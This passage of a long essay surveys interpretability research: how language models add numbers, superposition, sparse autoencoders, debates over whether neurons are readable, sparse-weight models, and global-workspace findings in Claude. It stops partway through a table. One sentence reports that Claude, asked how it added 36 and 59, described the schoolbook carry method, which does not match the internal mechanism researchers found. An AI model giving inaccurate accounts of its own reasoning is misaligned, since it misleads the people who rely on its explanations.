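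They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Other rules could partly make up for the missing one. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

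But the matching was fairly loose. A neuron counted as following a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped with the rule's problems by more than 60%. The researchers had also chosen the types of rule by looking for patterns people would recognise. The results show that the neurons matter for particular kinds of problem, but don't rule out a simpler description of what the neurons do together.

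### A helix and two parallel paths

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose such a description in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the closely related Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

They found that the models represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. The circle that repeats every 10 numbers shows the last digit clearly, because neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on it. On the circle that repeats every 100, they are only 3.6 degrees apart, so it gives a rougher idea of the number's size.

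In GPT-J, attention in the middle layers copies the two numbers' helices to the position where the answer will appear. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a problem with one number changed, then replaced the activations for that number with a helix for the original. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 points. Using the original activations raised it by 8.3, and using an equally flexible curve without circles raised it by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

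They could not find the exact step that combines two helices into one. They also suspect this method may be one of several working together, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix of the sum has less influence on the answer.

In a third account, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught at school.

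A narrow rule can be useful in many subjects. The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like addition. In one list of astronomical measurements, it helps predict that a period of 38 or 39 minutes that started at minute 6 will end at minute 45. In a reference to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, it helps predict the year, 1995. When researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

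### Do these accounts conflict?

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* agree more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 is responding to a position on the helix's circle with period 10, and one that responds to answers between 150 and 180 is responding to a rough size. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* found a similar division, with attention layers mostly computing properties such as whether the answer is even, and MLP layers estimating its size. Much of the evidence for the bag of heuristics comes from later layers, which Kantamneni and Tegmark say turn the helix for the sum into an answer.

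They disagree about how the rules depend on each other. If the model first builds one representation of the sum, the later rules all use it, and a researcher can study that representation. If each rule instead takes the two original numbers as its input, there is no shared representation to study. The tests on GPT-J favour a shared representation, but the evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

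The length of the explanation also depends on the level of detail. An accurate account of how a model carries out a mechanism can be long even when the idea behind it is short. "Turn the numbers into helices and combine them" fits in a sentence, but to describe the neurons that do this in GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a formula with 27 parameters to each of 4,587 neurons, or about 124,000 parameters in all. The fitted neurons achieved about 75% of the real neurons' performance.

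The models' errors also suggest that they have not learned the school method, which works for numbers of any length. All three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models did worse on larger numbers. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) attributes many addition errors to a rule that looks only one digit ahead. A model that writes a sum from left to right has to know whether later digits will produce a carry. In 445 + 355, the hundreds digits add up to 7 and the tens digits to 9, so the answer starts with 7 unless the units digits produce a carry. They do, and the answer is 800, but a model that looks only one digit ahead can't know this. With random digits, such cases come up 10% of the time for two numbers, 20% for three and 30% for four, which fits the finding that the rule works fairly well for two numbers and fails for more.

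*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence for a shared mechanism. When Llama-3.1-8B is asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 that it uses for ordinary numbers, and then converts 14 to February. The model also arranges the months in a circle, and a researcher who looked only at that circle would have wrongly guessed that it adds modulo 12. It uses the same adding mechanism for several kinds of question, which is a small example of the generality that the compact-core view predicts.

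All the models in these studies whose size is public are small by current standards. TechNode reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, about 350 times as many as Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models may add numbers differently.

### Board games, planets and memorised text

Rules of thumb can also produce something that looks like a model of the world. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could still read the state of the board from its activations. A 2024 analysis found that the network relies on many heuristics, such as rules about which discs change colour when a piece lands on a particular square. Nikankin and colleagues point out that such rules can be enough for a small board, but that no rule of thumb is likely to cover every possible sum.

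In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, to see whether it would use Newton's law of gravitation. The predicted forces followed a nonsensical law, which changed from one set of solar systems to another. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model had learned heuristics for the original task. It may instead have learned something closer to Newton's law but not used it after the extra training. Either way, its accurate predictions were poor evidence that it was using a short general law.

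In the 2025 paper *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Jack Merullo and colleagues used curvature to look for general mechanisms in language models. Curvature here measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights shift in a given direction. Averaged over a large amount of text, it is high for directions that many predictions depend on and low for those that matter only to a few passages. After the researchers removed the low-curvature directions, the models recited much less memorised text and got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts from memory, but they could still reason logically and answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant facts.

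Arithmetic therefore grouped with stored facts. Merullo and colleagues suggest that it depends on specialised directions even when the model hasn't memorised the particular sum. This doesn't settle whether those directions contain an algorithm, because curvature measures how widely a model uses a mechanism, not how short its description is. Few texts require addition, so even a perfect Clock algorithm might look specialised by this measure.

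### What decides which solution a network learns

The modulo 113 network came to use the general method partly because of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. A network that stores thousands of separate answers needs larger weights than one that uses the trigonometric method. Nanda and colleagues found that the general method developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and that accuracy on new pairs jumped as the memorised answers faded. Without weight decay or something similar, accuracy on new pairs never jumped. With enough training pairs, the network learned the general method without its accuracy on new pairs first lagging behind.

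Language models seem to develop differently. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at several points between steps 23,000 and 143,000 of its training. The arithmetic rules built up gradually, and they found no sign that these rules had replaced an earlier method or were being replaced by a better one. They suggest that models may settle on simple strategies early and then keep reinforcing them. A rule that helps with some sums improves predictions immediately, and arithmetic is only a small part of the training text, so there may be little pressure to replace a rule that usually works.

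How a model does arithmetic also depends on how it receives numbers. Llama 3 treats any number below 1,000 as a single unit, so it can't simply add the digits column by column. Other models, such as Gemma-2-9B, receive each digit separately and need some way to combine them. Nikankin and colleagues expect such models to work differently, as do Kantamneni and Tegmark.

These findings suggest that a network is more likely to learn a short algorithm if the task has one that suits the network's design, if separate rules would leave serious errors, and if training penalises large weights. This is only a rough guide, because no experiment has yet varied all of these factors in a large language model. It applies to each skill separately, so the same model could learn a short algorithm for one task and a collection of rules for another.

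### When several explanations fit

All of this evidence depends on methods that can find structure where there is none. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because it tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results for neural networks. In its own demonstration, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activations appeared to track whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on them predicted this better than chance.

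The model's random calculations had preserved some information about the words in the review, and the classifier learned to use it. The classifier's success shows that the information was present, not that the model used it. Other studies cited in the paper report that sparse autoencoders find meaningful-looking features in random transformers, and that methods for finding circuits produce explanations of random networks.

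The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of a network. Twenty are enough for a basic test, because the probability that the real network would give a stronger result than all of them by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The studies of addition include related controls, such as the helix fitted to shuffled numbers and the comparison with neurons from rules that didn't apply.

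Such controls can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and either is enough to produce the right answer. Removing one has no effect, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. A researcher who looks for the smallest working circuit will find one that contains only one of them, which could be either. The paper describes exhaustive studies of tiny networks in which many incompatible circuits fitted the same behaviour, even after the researchers kept only the accurate ones with no unnecessary parts.

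More varied experiments can rule out some explanations. In the example, removing both neurons together would show that the network needs at least one of them. If several explanations still fit, the paper advises researchers to report them all. These explanations agree on familiar inputs but may predict different behaviour on new ones, so the choice between them matters more there.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test for whether two models solve a task in the same way, without needing to know what that way is. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the task, then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variants or to those of the other model. If the two models use the same method, the model's own variants and the other model should each be the closer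 match about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If a model's own variants are always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva built transformers by hand to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their methods sorted the list and two counted its entries. The test gave an average score of 0.43 between different sorting methods, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. All the models were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

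They also tried it on language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Average scores within the GPT-2 and Pythia families were 0.73 or higher, compared with 0.13 between the families. A researcher might therefore learn how the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model does this task by studying one with 160 million weights. But making the variants requires knowing which parts of each model matter for the task, so the test depends on someone having already found the right circuit.

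## Can a network be split into parts that make sense on their own?

In the studies of addition, researchers chose a task and then looked for the parts of a network that perform it. To understand a whole model piece by piece, they would have to divide it without knowing its tasks in advance. They would also need parts that people can read and that interact little with each other, and a part can meet one of these requirements without the other. Similarly, a clause in a contract may be easy to read even though its effect depends on definitions elsewhere in the document.

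Neurons are the obvious parts to try. Most of a transformer's neurons are in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes each word position separately. An MLP neuron takes input from the residual stream, computes one number, and adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to that number. If every neuron stood for one concept, the neurons would be parts that make sense on their own.

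### More features than neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they seem to respond to unrelated things, like the cat-and-car neuron described earlier. A LessWrong post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, argues that superposition is only one possible explanation for this. A network with exactly as many features as neurons could also spread each feature over several neurons, which would make every neuron look polysemantic without any superposition.

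Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that superposition can happen. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then restore it. When each feature was rarely present, the networks stored more features than they had numbers to store them in, and arranged them in regular shapes.

For example, five features can share two neurons if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The network detects each feature by computing how far the activations point in its direction. If one feature is present at strength 1, its own direction gives 1, the two neighbouring directions give cos 72° = 0.31, and the other two give −0.81. The network then subtracts 0.31 from each value and turns anything negative into zero, which leaves 0.69 for the feature that is present and zero for the rest.

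This fails when certain features occur together. Suppose both neighbours of a feature are present, but the feature itself is not. Each neighbour's direction gives only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the direction between them gives 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the subtraction, only the absent feature appears to be present. A network gains from superposition only if such combinations are rare.

Superposition would make a network harder to split into parts that make sense on their own. A researcher who looked at one neuron would see fragments of several features, and unrelated features would still interfere with each other.

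### What sparse autoencoders lose

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo the overlap. An autoencoder takes a list of activations *x* and calculates a much longer list of feature strengths, *f* = max(0, *Wx* + *c*). It then rebuilds the activations as *x̂* = *Df* + *b*, where each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make this total as small as possible:

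‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*f*ᵢ|

The first term penalises differences between the rebuilt activations and the real ones. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then use the texts that activate each feature to work out what it stands for.

The activations an autoencoder rebuilds never match the originals exactly. Researchers can measure the effect by substituting them for the originals and checking how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, 2024) estimated that doing this at a single layer usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit would require substitutions at several layers, which could worsen the model's predictions further. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to get right,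 and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway. They may be useful for finding a concept, but a guarantee about the model would also have to cover whatever the autoencoder left out.

### The return to neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, questioned whether circuit research needed autoencoders at all. They gave Llama 3.1 8B beginnings of sentences such as "The parents" and measured *m*, the difference between its scores for the right verb form ("are") and the wrong one ("is"). They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on *m*, kept the top ones as a circuit, and froze all the others at their average activations. The circuit's faithfulness is

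(*m* with only the circuit − *m* with everything frozen) ÷ (*m* in the full model − *m* with everything frozen)

A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to 1, and freezing only those neurons removed nearly all of the model's ability to choose. Autoencoder features gave circuits of similar size and quality. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had measured the output of the MLP, where the neurons' contributions are already added together. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

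The links between neurons were less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 links to get above 80% faithfulness. Since each link joins two neurons, that averages 200 links per neuron, compared with the ten assumed in the optimistic version of the earlier interaction count. A small set of neurons can therefore account for most of a model's behavior on a task and still depend heavily on one another.

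When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a version of the model used 257 influential neurons, and Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. Suppressing the ones for Texas made the model name the capitals of other states. But the researchers concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata, followed in October. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped write *Zoom In*, now thinks the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. In *Zoom In*, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit that appears to store a feature this way.

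InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts but still didn't mix unrelated ones. For example, a single neuron covered many kinds of car.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training, each extending an earlier one. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An explanation like this could connect almost any two things after the fact, so it would be more convincing if researchers could predict what a neuron will detect next.

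Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can do different things. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but both the models and the tools changed between then and 2026. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations a researcher includes.

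The same month, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reported that many learned features are copies of neurons. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate what an MLP does to its input. Across 13 transcoders, features that closely matched a single neuron made up nearly half of the active features in late layers, but far fewer in early ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a transcoder twice, from different random weights. Only about 22,000 of a million features appeared both times, and almost half of those matched single neurons. It is hard to argue that a feature is part of the model if it disappears when researchers retrain the transcoder.

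However, learned features did better on fine distinctions. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases. The best learned feature was active on the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron was active in almost none. In one test, the model Gemma 3 4B had no neuron for "red" and used three neurons that each responded to several things. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as learned features when strongly active, but harder when weakly active.

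### Describing neurons automatically

No person can examine millions of neurons, so the case for neurons as meaningful parts also depends on automated descriptions. In the usual method, a language model reads the passages that activate a neuron most and writes down what they have in common. A second model then uses the description to predict where the neuron will be active, and the accuracy of those predictions is the description's score.

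Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on the neurons as well. They tested the resulting descriptions in three ways:

- A model that had read the description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, compared with random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
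- Agents used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results. The description "text about ships" would easily distinguish text that activates a Titanic neuron from random text, even though it would not distinguish that neuron from one for ships in general. The repair test is harder to pass because the simulated activations have to work in the model.

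Tigges and colleagues also ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which removing the weakest 92% of activations raised the model's error by 2.9%. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model. Each of its MLPs consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each word. In every layer, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts.

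Descriptions of what activates a neuron can miss what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined a neuron in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that is active for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream (the program is called John the Ripper), but its automatic description didn't mention John.

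Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to translate the neurons' outputs into words. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is strong evidence that the outputs are readable, but it doesn't show how many different situations activate a neuron or which later parts of the network use its output. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which stood for related concepts, so knowledge of a fact can be readable even when it is spread across many neurons.

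In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons chosen for their meaning to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### A smaller share but a larger number

The figure of 320 neurons came from one model. At the end of November, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* with measurements of 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error for each and counting how many neurons the model had to keep for each word or word fragment. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many. The number needed also rose with model size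 in the other three families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models.

| Family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per word or fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

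inneratom-ai also pointed out that Tigges and colleagues had left one expert in each layer untouched because it is always on. Including that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the words. A neuron that only ever receives words about football will seem to specialise in football.

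The number of neurons matters more than the share to someone who has to read them. But part of the increase may come from the measure. Larger models make smaller errors, so allowing a 2.9% rise in error is a stricter limit for them. The count is consistent with the 200-neuron circuit that Arora and colleagues found, because choosing between "is" and "are" takes far fewer neurons than assigning a probability to every possible next word.

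Superposition may also exist in only some parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. If so, Cammarata could be right about the neurons, but their outputs could still interfere with each other in the residual stream, which all the layers share.

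To test the 90% figure fairly, several people would have to label the same random sample of neurons, weak activations included, without knowing which came from a trained network and which from a randomised one. They would need to agree beforehand on what counts as one job. Researchers could then check whether the labels predict what the neurons do on the unfamiliar texts testingthewaters asked for. inneratom-ai is planning a labelling study. Even if the study confirmed the figure, it would show only that neurons are readable, because a neuron with one clear job can still affect thousands of others.

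### Neurons that work without their neighbours

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, came closer to testing interaction. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts, recorded which neurons influenced each prediction most, and grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together. They then tested each group on new prompts. A group passed if switching it off changed the prediction and switching off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers left the prediction almost unchanged.

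One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Each neuron is in a different layer, and the six layers contain 86,016 neurons in total. Shilov and colleagues measured how much removing neurons changed the model's probabilities for the next word, with 0 meaning no change. Removing the six neurons typically produced a change of 4.99. Removing everything except those six and four others, which are among the most important neurons in their layers for more than a fifth of all prompts, produced a change of only 0.053, so the group barely needs the neurons around it for this task.

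The six neurons in the group do depend on each other. Removing any one of them had almost no effect, because the others compensated. But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, a single neuron was critical.

Such groups explained only a small part of the model's behaviour. Shilov and colleagues found a group of up to 128 neurons that passed the tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. They found groups that passed in at least twelve layers together for 3.3% of prompts. The method may have missed some groups, since it examined only the last position of each prompt and didn't allow groups of the same size to share neurons. It also left attention and all the other layers running, so a group that passed could still depend on them.

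### Training networks to come apart

If ordinary training produces tangled networks, developers could train networks that are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

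The OpenAI team then chose 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 links, and works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
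2. In a later layer, attention uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

The main components of this circuit have 41 links to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. This is unusually direct evidence of parts that interact little, because all other possible links have a weight of exactly zero. To find out what else might disturb the circuit, a researcher could check the 32 links it doesn't use.

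Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a failure. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute that average and make the model close only one bracket when two are needed. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

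The main drawback of sparse models is that they are very inefficient to train and run. Because of this, Gao and colleagues doubt they will ever match the leading models. The team also struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. It has therefore begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translator at each layer, so the sparse model can stand in for the ordinary one. As with autoencoders, this would raise the question of how much the translation loses.

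Later work found that even single weights can be readable in such models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations of when a weight matters for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, compared with almost none in ordinary models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) instead limited how many neurons could be active at once. Automatic descriptions of 100 of its neurons distinguished texts that activated them from texts that didn't with 87% accuracy. That was 43% better than for an ordinary network with the same error, which implies about 61% accuracy for the ordinary network. Guessing would give 50%. The test measured how readable the neurons were but didn't measure how they affect each other.

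### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition takes a trained model as it is and divides up its weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats the full list of weights θ as a sum of components:

θ = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*_C

Each component is a list as long as θ and can involve many neurons and several layers. The method chooses components to minimise the description length of the network's behaviour, averaged over the training data, where the description for each input covers only the components used for that input. Suppose a network stores 1,000 facts and each question requires one. If one component held all the facts, the description for every question would have to include all 1,000. With one fact per component, it would include only one. Splitting a fact into two components would make the description longer again, because it would have to include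 both.

Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey (2025) found that this method needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings. Their replacement, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, estimates which components the network needs for a given input and then removes the others by random amounts. If the output stays the same regardless of the amounts removed, those components don't matter for that input, even in combination. This tests for separation as well as readability, but Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey demonstrated it on small networks, mostly artificial ones whose mechanisms they already knew. Linsefors reports that a later method from Goodfire, called VPD, found fewer active components in a model's MLPs than there were neurons, although superposition in the neurons would lead one to expect more components than neurons.

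### Directions and skills that overlap

Other experiments suggest that readable parts may not combine in simple ways. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, studied steering vectors, the directions that researchers add to activations in representation engineering. If each direction stood for one concept, doubling a vector would strengthen its effect, and adding two vectors would produce both effects. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt created these vectors deliberately, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are. Even so, they show that testing parts one at a time may not reveal what the parts do together.

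*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same picture in different ways. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its brightness, so the researchers could draw each neuron's output as an image. Some of the networks came from a website where people had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others in the ordinary way to reproduce the same pictures.

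In the bred network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth while the rest of the face stayed intact. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort several things at once. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because it builds one idea in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because it mixes up things that should vary separately. The two networks' outputs matched almost perfectly, so good performance doesn't guarantee an orderly internal structure. However, reusable parts are of little use to a network that learns one picture, and they may be much more useful to a language model that has to predict billions of different sentences.

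In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Eric Michaud, Asher Parker-Sartori and Max Tegmark (2025) tried to cut general networks down to a single skill by removing the parts that skill didn't need. They found that skills often don't belong to any one set of removable parts, but that removing parts could still work better than training a small network to imitate the large one. They also tried extra training that gathers the wanted skill into fewer parts. In an artificial task where complex skills build on simpler ones, networks sometimes had to practise a broad range of skills to learn a narrow one.

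Two skills may share neurons because both use the same general mechanism, which a researcher could learn once and then recognise in both. It may also be that training just happened to put both in the same neurons, in which case a researcher gains nothing by studying them together.

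## Do language models contain a general-purpose core?

If two skills share a general mechanism, it could be a procedure, such as a single search that can plan for any goal. It could also be only a shared place where separate processes store results that the others can use, which would fit the collection view as well as the compact-core view.

### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars described such a place in a 1988 theory of consciousness. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, for tasks such as vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and mostly can't use one another's results. A small amount of information at a time enters a "global workspace" that all the processors can read, and people are conscious of whatever is in it. The theory could be right about how the processors cooperate even if it is wrong about consciousness.

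A workspace reduces the number of connections processors need. A hundred processors need 4,950 links to connect every pair directly, but only a hundred if each one reads from and writes to a shared workspace. They can also combine for a task that is new to all of them.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe two signs of a workspace in the brain. One is limited capacity, which is why people concentrating on a task can fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. The other is ignition. As a faint stimulus is made stronger, the brain's response jumps at a threshold instead of growing smoothly. The jump comes about a quarter of a second after the stimulus and produces a sustained state across many regions. A stimulus exactly at the threshold causes the jump on some trials and not on others.

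### Reading the words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported something similar in Claude. People can usually put the contents of their workspace into words, so Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their tool is the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap also applied to single neurons. It works in three steps:

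1. Run the model on a text and pick a layer and a word position. For each number in the residual stream there, calculate how a tiny increase would change the last layer's residual stream, at that position and at all later ones. The table of these effects is a Jacobian.
2. Do this for many positions in 1,000 texts and average the tables. This gives one table, *J*, for each layer.
3. To read a new activation *h*, multiply it by *J*, then apply the model's usual final step, which turns last-layer activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The words with the highest scores are the reading.

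The formula is lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)), where norm rescales the numbers in *Jh*, *W* turns them into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The averaging separates a state's general effect on what the model says from its effect in one text. For example, in a text about legs, a nudge towards "spider" might also raise the score of "eight". In most texts it wouldn't, so the average mainly reflects the tendency to say "spider". An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and applies the final step directly, which works well only in late layers.

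The lens gives every word a direction in the residual stream at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions, usually at most 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings were mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, they reflected ideas related to the task, and after that they mostly showed the next word.

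### A small share of the activity

To find out whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations, Gurnee and colleagues split Claude's representations of concepts in two. They recorded the activations just before Claude answered a request to describe a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then separated the J-space part, which 16 lens directions could reproduce, from the remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance, a measure of its size.

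Next, they asked Claude to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the representation of its chosen item for that of another, changing either the J-space part or the remainder, with equal strength. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%, and in none when they held the J-space part fixed. So a small part of the representation determined almost all of what Claude reported.

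Claude also uses the J-space for reasoning that it doesn't write down. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens before it answers. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

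Exchanging the animals took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answers, typically by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that Claude identifies the animal first and then uses it to compute the number. If exchanging the animals worked because the direction for "ant" already contained some of the direction for "6", both exchanges should take effect in the same layers. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

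Many processes can use the same content. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The matching answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, whose directions were only weakly active beforehand. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

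### What works without the workspace

Claude often uses the same information without going through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
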